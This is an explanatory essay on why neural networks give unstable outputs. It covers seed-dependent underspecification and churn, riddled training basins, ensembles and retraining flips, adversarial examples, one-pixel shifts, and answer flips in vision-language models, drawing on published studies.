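In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-back examples from the same source as the training data. Statisticians already knew the idea as the Rashomon effect. D'Amour and colleagues looked for it in the kinds of networks that companies and hospitals use.

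They distinguish it from a more familiar failure, in which the data mislead every network in the same way. For example, a skin-cancer classifier came to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any network that scored well on those photographs would probably have done the same. If all failures were of this kind, two identically trained networks would have the same faults, so testing one would reveal the faults of the other.

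### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate all the random choices in a run. On ordinary test photographs, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points.

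The copies differed much more on degraded versions of the same photographs. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its value on the ordinary photographs. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A pair of copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and to 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase comes from the choice of categories, since pairs disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs in the categories that ObjectNet covers.

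A bigger network with far more training data reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. The same experiment with 30 copies of a large classifier, pre-trained on 300 million images, gave 86.2% accuracy and 6.4% disagreement on ImageNet, but 25.3% disagreement on ObjectNet. Ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

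Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) followed this up in medicine in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five kinds of medical image. All copies of a design began from the same pre-trained network, and only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. The share of images on which the copies gave conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood-cell images, to half, for one design on breast ultrasounds. An image counts as conflicting if even one of the 50 copies differs from the rest, so a typical pair disagrees less often. The ultrasound networks also had only 546 training images.

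Lockfisch and colleagues regard nearly all the copies as equally good because their overall accuracies did not differ significantly, but that is a lenient test. Under a stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, only 12% of the other copies of one abdominal CT classifier were indistinguishable from the best copy. Still, in all 20 combinations, at least one other copy matched the best one.

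Underspecification can also arise after training, in the less common systems that keep adjusting their weights during use. Such a system has no correct labels to learn from, so it typically changes its weights to make its scores more decisive. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method five times on blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. All five runs became almost equally decisive, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

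### Where the differences between runs come from

A training run usually involves several sources of variation:

- The program draws the initial weights at random.
- It shuffles the training examples, so each run processes them in a different order.
- It flips, crops or shifts the training images at random to add variety, which engineers call augmentation.
- Some training methods switch off randomly chosen units at each step.
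- The hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, as it can when a finished network runs.

The usual measure of how much two separately trained networks differ is churn, the share of inputs on which they give different answers. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can have a churn from 0%, if they give identical answers, to 20%, if they never get the same image wrong.

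Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. For each source, they trained a 14-layer classifier 100 times on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, holding the other sources fixed. Churn was 10.7% when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% for data order, 10.7% for augmentation and 10.5% for hardware arithmetic. When all four varied at once, it was still 10.7%.

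The sources have equal effects because training magnifies any difference. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the training data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%, but across many such pairs the churn was 10.6%, about as high as if every weight had been given a new starting value. When they repeated the test on a model without hidden layers, no test answers changed, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

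Churn depends heavily on the task, as these averages show.

| Networks and test images | Accuracy | Churn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 99.1% | 0.6% | Summers and Dinneen |
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 10.7% | Summers and Dinneen |
| Large pre-trained network, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | D'Amour and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | D'Amour and colleagues |
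| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.9% | 20.7% | Summers and Dinneen |
| Large pre-trained network, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | D'Amour and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | D'Amour and colleagues |

Networks can have similar test accuracy and still give different outputs for many images. The accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.10 percentage points, yet any two of them classified about a fifth of the photographs differently.

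Starting from a pre-trained network makes training less sensitive to small disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy slightly and then trained both identically. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded fast. Summers and Dinneen had seen it decline more slowly, perhaps because their random disturbances continued until the end of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues also found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although how much more varied greatly between tasks. The pre-trained medical classifiers that Lockfisch and colleagues studied still disagreed, but giving a whole layer new random weights is a much larger disturbance than changing one weight.

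The training objective may also matter. According to *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), two chest X-ray networks trained on labels, identical except for their random seed, largely treat different X-rays as most alike. Results are more consistent between networks trained with other objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The comparison used three seeds for each objective.

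### Riddled basins

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) argues that in deep learning, knowing the starting conditions more exactly often doesn't make the result easier to predict, even when tiny differences in those conditions change the result.

Training can be treated as movement through a space with one dimension per weight. An end state that draws in other points is an attractor, and all the starting points that lead to it form its basin of attraction. Similarly, where a raindrop lands on a mountain range determines which river it joins, and the watershed separates one river's basin from the next.

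Suppose we know each initial weight to within an error ε, and let f(ε) be the chance that two starting points this close together lead to different end states. For small ε, f(ε) is proportional to ε^φ, where φ is the uncertainty exponent. If the boundary between starting points with different end states is smooth, φ = 1. Only points within about ε of the boundary are then in doubt, so halving ε halves f(ε). In general, halving f(ε) requires 2^(1/φ) times more precision, which is 4 times for φ = 0.5 and 1,024 times for φ = 0.1. If φ = 0, more precision does not reduce f(ε).

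In many systems, the boundaries between starting points that lead to different end states are fractal, which means they show new detail at every magnification. An ordinary fractal boundary can be very intricate and still take up no volume. Almost every starting point then has a small region around it in which all points lead to the same end state, so a precise enough measurement of the starting point is sufficient to predict the outcome. In a riddled basin, every region around a point, however small, has some fraction of its volume that leads to a different end state. The exact starting point still determines the outcome, but approximate knowledge of the starting point never makes the outcome certain.

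Ly and Gong first show how riddling arises in a small network with one input, two hidden units, one output and four weights. The hidden units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. If the two units have identical weights at any point in training, they receive identical updates and stay identical. Similarly, if their weights are exact opposites, they stay opposite. Most runs end in one of these two states, and in some the weights grow without limit.

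At a high learning rate (large training steps), the two units in the identical state stay equal, but their shared weights change chaotically. A small difference between the units shrinks on average, but it grows near certain points, and a run that comes too close to one can escape towards another end state. Because the chaotic motion keeps returning near these points, starting positions that lead to an escape are scattered throughout the basin. Ly and Gong measured an uncertainty exponent of 0.080, so halving the chance of a different outcome requires specifying the starting position about 5,800 times more precisely.

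They then trained a 12-layer image classifier with 12,036 weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They fixed the order of the data and used a processor that repeats its arithmetic exactly, so that only the starting weights varied. Here the end states differ in which units of the last hidden layer have shrunk to almost nothing. One grid of about 65,000 starting points led to 1,772 different end states. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Even when two starting points differed only in the least significant bit of a weight, 47.7% of pairs reached different end states.

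The effect on the answers was much smaller. Churn levelled off at about 2.9%, however close the starting points were. Two networks can end in different states, by this definition, and still agree on about 97% of digits. An exponent of zero means only that churn does not shrink with precision, and it does not measure how large the churn is.

This evidence calls for caution. The main network is tiny by current standards, uses tanh, and learned from data in which half the labels were deliberately wrong. Ly and Gong repeated the experiment with correct labels and found a churn of 3.5%, and they report similar behaviour with ReLU and other designs, among some 500,000 networks in all. But they checked the mathematical conditions for riddling only in the four-weight model. In the larger networks they found signs consistent with riddling, which they call a "candidate organizing principle". True riddling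 concerns arbitrarily small distances, and no experiment on a digital computer can examine differences smaller than the last bit.

Engineers can also reduce the effect by lowering the learning rate. With correct labels and a learning rate 100 times lower, churn fell to about 0.4%. Lower learning rates made training less successful in most of the configurations that Ly and Gong tried, but not in this one. Training again with the same seed, the same data and exactly repeatable arithmetic produces the same network, bit for bit, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary.

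### Whether the variation is harmless

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (first titled "Calibrated Chaos") that differences between runs hardly matter on average. Jordan trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points, a gap that seems to favor training many networks and keeping the best one.

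But the best runs were just lucky. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. After removing the variation due to the limited set of test images, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs is about 0.03 points, both on this dataset and on ImageNet.

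Errors on different images are almost independent, which is why they average out. One CIFAR-10 image got the correct label in 36.2% of training runs and another in 60.7%. If the two errors were independent, both labels would be right in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each run is like flipping a differently weighted coin for each image, so the total number of correct labels barely changes between runs.

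Jordan also shows that test scores must vary somewhat if the share of networks choosing a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among images that 30% to 40% of the networks call a cat, 30% to 40% should be cats. For tasks with two categories, the variance of the test error is then about the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With a 10% error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is about √(0.1/20,000), or 0.22 percentage points, even if all the networks are equally good.

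Jordan's conclusion covers only new images of the same kind as the training data, so it is consistent with the work on underspecification. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, nearly eight times that on ordinary photographs. Jordan does not establish why. A possible cause, based on the two-weight model, is that training data constrain the weights only for inputs like those in the data, so the seed has more influence on other inputs.

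Even on familiar images, a stable average accuracy is little help to a person who depends on one output. If a patient's scan were like the CIFAR-10 image that 36.2% of runs got right, whether the diagnosis was right would depend on the random seed an engineer picked for training. One can reply that this patient has no special grounds for complaint, because some errors are unavoidable, no seed produces noticeably fewer of them, and a different seed would only have shifted some errors to other patients.

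Lockfisch and colleagues answer that patients are entitled to more than good average performance. They draw on a philosophical argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong only when some other right requires reasons for it. They see such rights in medicine, to consistent treatment based on evidence and to informed consent, which a patient can hardly give to a diagnosis that an equally good network would have reversed.

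A wrong diagnosis may be no worse for having depended on the random seed used in training, but the clinic could have found out that the case was doubtful by comparing several equally good networks and seeing that they disagreed. It can't do this with only one network.

### Combining several networks

The standard remedy is an ensemble. Engineers train several networks separately, run them all on each image, and average their scores or take a vote. Combining the outputs tends to cancel out the random part of each. Summers and Dinneen measured the churn between whole ensembles on CIFAR-10.

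| Networks in each ensemble | Churn between two ensembles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% |

Accuracy improves too, by 1.8 points for an ensemble of two. But an ensemble of 20 networks takes 20 times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Summers and Dinneen reduced the training computation by building an ensemble from five copies of one network, saved at different moments of a single training run. This lowered churn to 6.1%, and to 4.6% when they also averaged over flipped and cropped copies of each test image. The same combination worked less well on ImageNet, where churn fell from 20.7% to 13.1%.

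An ensemble's answers are more repeatable than a single network's, but they can still be wrong. A majority vote of 101 networks would be right about 99 times in 100 on the CIFAR-10 image that 60.7% of single networks label correctly. On the image that only 36.2% label correctly, the vote would be wrong nearly every time if most of the mistaken networks chose the same label. If that image were a patient's scan, a single network would have about a one-in-three chance of diagnosing it correctly, and voting would remove almost all of that chance.

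An ensemble also cannot correct errors that all its members share, and these are common. The large pre-trained networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested each mislabelled 13.8% of ImageNet photographs, but a typical pair gave different labels on only 6.4%, so both gave the same wrong label on at least 7.4%. Lockfisch and colleagues tried a rule for medical images under which an ensemble answers only if all its members agree and otherwise passes the case to an expert. The answers became more consistent in most combinations, but every network still gave the same wrong answer on some chest X-rays.

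### When engineers retrain the network

Companies regularly replace a network with a newer version after collecting more data or adding categories. *Positive-Congruent Training* uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip in this way. If accuracy on 1,000 images rises from 90% to 92%, the new network may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones, for a negative flip rate of 3%. The compressed ResNet-50 that Rane tested also corrected some errors and introduced new ones.

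Adding training data does not prevent new errors. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the obvious way to update a classifier, which is to retrain the pre-trained network on the old and new data together. The result is more accurate overall but has a high negative flip rate, meaning that it misclassifies many inputs the old classifier got right. Reusing the old seed is unlikely to help. Changing a single bit in the weights was enough to produce full churn on CIFAR-10, and even one additional training image changes them by more than that.

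Ensembles only partly reduce the problem. Two ensembles of 20 networks, trained on identical data, still disagreed on 2% of CIFAR-10 images. Other methods train the new network to stay close to the old one's correct answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer negative flips, in which the new network misclassifies an image the old one got right, on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with no loss of overall accuracy. It also reports that negative flips are most likely when an update adds categories, and that they can affect even images on which the network was highly confident.

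A radiologist who has learned over a year which scans the old network misreads may therefore have to relearn this after an update, even if the new network is better on average. Formal proofs about the old network don't carry over either, because they hold for one set of weights and retraining replaces those weights.

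## How small changes to an image alter the output

A network with fixed weights can give different answers to two images that look the same to a person. A perturbation is a small change to an input that preserves its meaning for a person. A flip is a change in the network's answer caused by a perturbation.

Researchers first studied flips by causing them on purpose. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel photographs by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. These altered images are called adversarial examples. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained why they are easy to make. In their best-known example, a classifier labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and an almost identical copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

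Newer networks have the same weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran a standard attack on vision-language models, changing each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time, even when they restricted the changes to broad patterns of light and dark or to fine detail.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow's explanation starts from a weighted sum. Suppose an image has 150,528 colour values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a classifier's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat" is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. For one photograph, the dog score is 3 higher than the cat score, which softmax turns into 95% for dog and 5% for cat.

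An attacker now changes every colour value by one brightness level, or 1/255, lowering the values with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, but together the 150,528 changes lower it by about 5.9. The dog score is now 2.9 below the cat score, so the classifier labels the image as a cat with 95% confidence.

Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because about half would raise the output and half would lower it. Their total would typically be about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller than if they all pushed the same way (388 is the square root of 150,528, the number of values in the image). A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on an adversarial example that looks cleaner. The effect depends mostly on the direction of the change, meaning which values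 go up and which go down.

A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches between on and off, so for small changes to the image it behaves approximately like a single weighted sum. Attackers find which way to change each pixel with the same calculus that training uses, applied to the pixels instead of the weights.

Accidental changes rarely line up with the weights this well, but they can be much larger. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can turn a point on a sharp edge from black to white, a change of 255 levels. This is far more than proofs of robustness cover, yet a person still sees the same picture.

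### Why a one-pixel shift matters

A convolutional network applies the same small table of weights at every position in the image. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the results should too, and the label should stay the same. But the network also shrinks its grid of results from stage to stage, often by keeping only every second value.

Suppose one row of results is 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values gives 0 0 0 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 and the same rule gives 1 1 1 1, so the later layers receive the opposite input.

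This effect, called aliasing, occurs when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail and record a false pattern instead. It also makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards in films. The usual remedy is to blur before discarding values. Averaging each value with its neighbour turns both rows into a constant 0.5, so the shift no longer matters, but it also removes the stripes. Blurring doesn't eliminate aliasing completely, because aliasing also arises in the nonlinear layers, as *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out. A function with a sharp corner, such as ReLU, creates fine detail that was not in its input.

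Vision transformers add a further difficulty because they divide the image into patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. When the picture moves sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so all 196 change. Michaeli and Soudry report that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. They redesigned the layers to avoid aliasing, and their network resisted the most harmful shifts better than others of similar size while keeping competitive accuracy. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes leaving the network unchanged, running it several times with the patch grid in different positions, and averaging the results, which multiplies the computation.

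Many systems also resize images before the network receives them, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of several old ones. Trimming a few pixels from the border before resizing changes these averages across the whole picture.

### Shifts that a camera would make

Engineers have tried to keep shifts in an image from changing a network's output, either by training the network on huge, varied collections of images or by redesigning its layers according to sampling theory. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested both approaches on leading networks of the time in *Lost in Translation*.

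Much of the earlier work had used cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. But when a real camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture and a new part enters. Shifman and Weiss imitated this by cropping a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel one and then moving the crop by one pixel. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stayed inside every possible crop.

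Shifman and Weiss checked whether the network's label changed and whether its representation changed. The representation is the list of several hundred or more numbers that a network computes before choosing a label. Other software often uses it directly, for example to search for similar pictures. Shifman and Weiss counted the representation as changed if a different picture, out of about 1,300 in the same category, became the most similar one.

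| Network | Label changes, random one-pixel shift | Label changes, worst one-pixel shift | Most similar picture changes, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| open-CLIP, trained on 2 billion images with captions | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2, a large vision transformer | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC, designed to avoid aliasing | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

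The last column is the source of the paper's main result, that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images. This test is strict because all the candidate pictures belong to the same category, so several may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change in the representation can change which one is most similar. Labels changed much less often, but one of the best classifiers of 2024 still gave a different label to about one photograph in 15 under the worst one-pixel shift. AFC is completely stable under cyclic shifts, but not under these more realistic ones.

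Shifman and Weiss propose crop selection, a remedy that needs no retraining. A simple formula scores every 140-pixel square within the 224-pixel image, and the network receives only the square with the highest score. If the picture moves by one pixel, the same square usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same numbers. The formula does not have to find the object, so even a fixed table of random weights works, as long as it always gives the same square the same score.

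The method also guarantees a minimum chance of selecting the same square after a shift, provided that every position is equally likely to be selected. There are 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 possible positions along each side, so the chance that the same square is selected for every one-pixel shift is at least (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, this minimum falls to 42%. The accuracy of the DINOv2 version in the table fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, although the paper's abstract reports a loss of about 1%. Crop selection makes the network more likely to receive the same input after a shift, but it doesn't make the network itself less sensitive.

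### How often vision-language models flip

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) extended such tests to vision-language models in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. In one example, a model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after they shifted the picture two pixels to the left. Its probabilities swung widely from one small shift to the next, rather than hovering around 50%.

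Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered copies of each image:

- eight cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels to the left or right
- eight copies with 4 to 16 pixels added to or cut from every side
- three copies reduced to 90% of their size, two of them with a plain border to restore the original dimensions
- two copies rotated by 30 degrees, one in each direction
- six copies with a few words written across the picture.

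They call an image visually stable for a given model if the model gives the same answer to the original and every copy. The entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, is then zero, where p is the share of answers of each kind. If one of the 28 answers differs, the entropy rises to 0.15, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69.

The main tests used NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about ordinary photographs that people answer easily. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on only 560 images. Newer models have since replaced both.

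| Model | Shifted copies that flip | Images that flip on at least one shift | All altered copies that flip | Images that flip at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 6% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 49% |
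| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 14% | 93% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B keeps its answer on 93% of altered copies, but for more than a third of images, its answer changes on at least one altered copy. A company could truthfully report either figure. The 93% is the better guide to what happens when an image changes once, while the other figure measures how many images have an unstable answer.

Flips are also concentrated on certain images. If each of the 27 copies had an independent 7% chance of flipping, 86% of images would flip at least once (1 − 0.93²⁷ = 0.86). Only 36% do, and those images flip on about five of their 27 copies on average.

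Some of these changes are less harmless than others. Rotating an image can change the right answer to a question about direction, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found that rotation also flipped models' answers to questions that don't depend on direction. Text in an image can act as an instruction to the model, which accounts for most of GPT-4o's 93%. Shifting the image is a cleaner test, and the two commercial models did no better on it than most of the smaller open models.

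How often the answer changes also depends on the kind of question. On SEED-Bench, another set of questions, shifts changed the answer at least once for 31% of images when the question was about counting objects or reading text, and for 14% when it was about the scene as a whole.

### Stable answers are more often right

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers were more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the NaturalBench questions correctly overall, but 88% when its answer was visually stable. This analysis counted 71% of images as stable, a larger share than the table implies. These figures imply that the model was right only about 56% of the time on the remaining 29%, which is not much better than guessing between two answers. When the answer also stayed the same across ten rewordings of the question and translation into 11 languages, it was right 91% of the time.

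Stability is partly a sign of confidence, since a model that strongly favours one answer is harder to push towards another. But after Rosenfeld and colleagues took confidence into account, about a quarter of the statistical link between stability under image changes and stability under translation remained.

Questions that make one model's answers unstable tend to do the same for other models, though the correlations are modest, between 0.11 and 0.35. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this overlap to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right, based only on how stable the answers of small open models were. Their predictor picked out 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it picked were correct, compared with 82% for Gemini overall. At the same level of reliability, Gemini's own confidence picked out only 21% of its correct answers. Such a predictor could serve as a warning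 signal, but about one in eight of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stable answers was wrong.

### Flips in both directions

Most of these flips can go unseen in accuracy scores, as can the changes that compression and retraining cause. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model from a newer family, with similar perturbations of SEED-Bench images. The answer flipped at least once for 37.6% of images, counting copies with words written on them. Shifts alone flipped the answer at least once for 16.8% of images, and for 6.2% of the shifted copies.

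For 27,944 shifted copies, 694 answers changed from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Despite these 1,312 changes, the number of right answers fell by only 76, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Hundreds more changed from one wrong answer to another.

Shifting an image could change the right answer to a question about position, so Wani and colleagues also tested changes that cannot move anything, using 100 images from another collection. Slight blurring flipped 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression flipped 7.4%, similar to the rates for shifts. Changes in brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8%.

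It would be natural to expect larger models to be more stable, but in three families Wani and colleagues found the reverse.

| Model | Accuracy | Images that flip at least once |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
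| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

A low flip rate is not always a good sign, because a model that always chose option A would never flip. The smallest LLaVA model is the most stable in the table, but its accuracy is not far above the 25% that guessing would achieve with four options.

The effect of model size is also less clear than the table suggests. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the older Qwen2.5-VL family, where the answer flipped for 52% of images with the 3B model and 36% with the 7B model. The two groups asked different questions and read off the answers in different ways. Together, their results show that larger models are not reliably more stable.

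### Newer and larger models

Tests on more recent commercial models suggest that large gains in accuracy do bring fewer flips. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made 15 slightly brighter or darker copies of the photograph or diagram in each physics question. The brighter copies look as if the camera had gathered about 37% to 57% more light. The researchers counted the questions on which a model's answer flipped at least once.

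| Model | Accuracy on original images | Questions that flip at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both date from 2026, though stronger models have appeared since. They have almost the same accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.8 flipped on more than twice as many questions, so accuracy alone does not determine stability. Some of their flips may have nothing to do with brightness, because commercial services can give different answers to identical requests. Sending each unchanged image 15 times would show how many. This doubt does not apply to the two open models, because Jung and colleagues ran them with settings that reproduced 1,040 responses exactly. On the copies where their answers flipped, the open models were right only about 30% of the time.

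All four models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which gives a small change to an image more chances to alter the answer. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B produced identical text about two nearly identical pictures of a robot until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The two texts then led to different answers. Jung and colleagues found that such splits usually occur where the two most likely next words have similar probabilities. These probabilities were less than 0.3 apart at 93% of the splits, compared with 12% of other points in the text.

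Even so, the model's confidence on the original image was a poor guide to whether its answer would flip. The chance of a flip stayed between 48% and 60% however confident the model had been. Rosenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong link between confidence and stability, perhaps because their models gave short answers without long reasoning. A model that reasons at length may start out confident and still reach an uncertain point many words later.

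Inside Gemma-3-12B, the changes that caused flips were no larger than those that did not, but they pointed in different directions. Direction also mattered more than size in the adversarial arithmetic. Jung and colleagues undid some flips by weakening the directions associated with them whenever the model's next-word prediction was uncertain. On the physics questions, this restored 64.5% of the answers that Qwen3-VL-8B had changed. However, it also changed 12.6% of the model's answers to unaltered images, and some of the original answers it restored were wrong.

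A model's answer can flip even when no pixel changes. A brain scan is a stack of slices that a doctor can view from top to bottom or bottom to top. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave models scans from 90 patients and asked which of two kinds of brain tumour each patient had, with "unsure" as a third option. They then reversed the order of the slices.

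With one type of scan, GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% of patients and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 11.1%. With a second type, on which both models were less accurate, the figures were 14.4% and 21.1%. MedGemma was the least stable, although its developers had adapted it to medicine. It changed its answer for 23.9% of patients with the first type of scan and 48.9% with the second. Swapping the order in which the question named the two tumours, a change with no medical meaning, altered MedGemma's answer for 59.1% and 67.8% of patients.

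### Stable networks that training does not find

Better training might remove flips, or they might be unavoidable. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that for some problems, stable and accurate networks exist but the standard approach to training cannot find them. That approach fixes the number and width of the layers first and then adjusts the weights.

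The proof uses problems in which each input has at least two numbers and the label is 0 or 1. The correct label depends only on the first number, x₁. As x₁ gets closer to zero, the label alternates between 0 and 1 in narrower and narrower bands. In the examples, however, the label can also be read from the second number, x₂, which is slightly above zero when the label is 1 and exactly zero when the label is 0.

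| x₁ | x₂ | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.400 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.222 | 0.001 | 1 |

The network 1,000 × ReLU(x₂) labels all these examples correctly, and would do the same for any others from the same source. But if x₂ changes from 0.001 to 0, the network's output changes from 1 to 0, although the correct label is still 1. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks had a similar fault.

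A stable network has to use x₁ instead of x₂, so its output must rise and fall once for every band. The output of a ReLU network of a given size can change direction only a limited number of times. With enough examples, there are more bands than the network can fit, and only a larger network can label them all without relying on x₂.

The theorem applies to ReLU networks with any fixed arrangement of layers, provided there are enough examples. With high probability, some network of that size labels every training and test example correctly. But every network of that size gives a wrong output for some input extremely close to at least one example. A single tiny change to at most two of the input numbers can cause errors on many examples at once. Training on adversarial examples cannot solve the problem, because the theorem covers all possible weights. Adding more data without enlarging the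 network can make the problem worse. A different, larger network is correct on every example and in a small region around each one.

We can infer little from these results about how often a small change to a photograph will alter a classifier's answer. Bastounis and colleagues constructed their problems for the proof and did not show that recognising dogs or pedestrians has the same structure. The theorem also applies only when the number of examples exceeds a constant times the 1.5 power of the product of the layer widths, with one added to each width. For two hidden layers of 100 units, that is about a million times the constant. For ten such layers it is about 10³⁰ times the constant, and no real dataset has close to 10³⁰ examples. Engineers also often choose larger networks when they have more data, which is compatible with the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that their result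 does not rule out a cure for instability, but that a cure will require a different method.

Their second theorem shows that for some training sets, a network that fits the data exists, but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute its outputs on those data with a guaranteed chance of success above one half, however long it runs. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can read each number in the data to any desired precision, but never exactly. The algorithm may then be unable to tell whether a number such as x₂ is zero or very small, and the best network can differ between the two cases. Stored photographs avoid this particular obstacle because their colour values are whole numbers, which a computer can read exactly.

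Colbrook, Antun and Hansen reached a related conclusion about scientific computing in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*. They describe well-behaved problems, in which small changes to the input should have only small effects on the solution. Good networks for these problems exist, but no training algorithm can compute them to the desired number of digits with a better than even chance. The obstacle can depend on the accuracy required. In some cases, an algorithm can use a limited number of examples to compute a network that is correct to two fewer digits.

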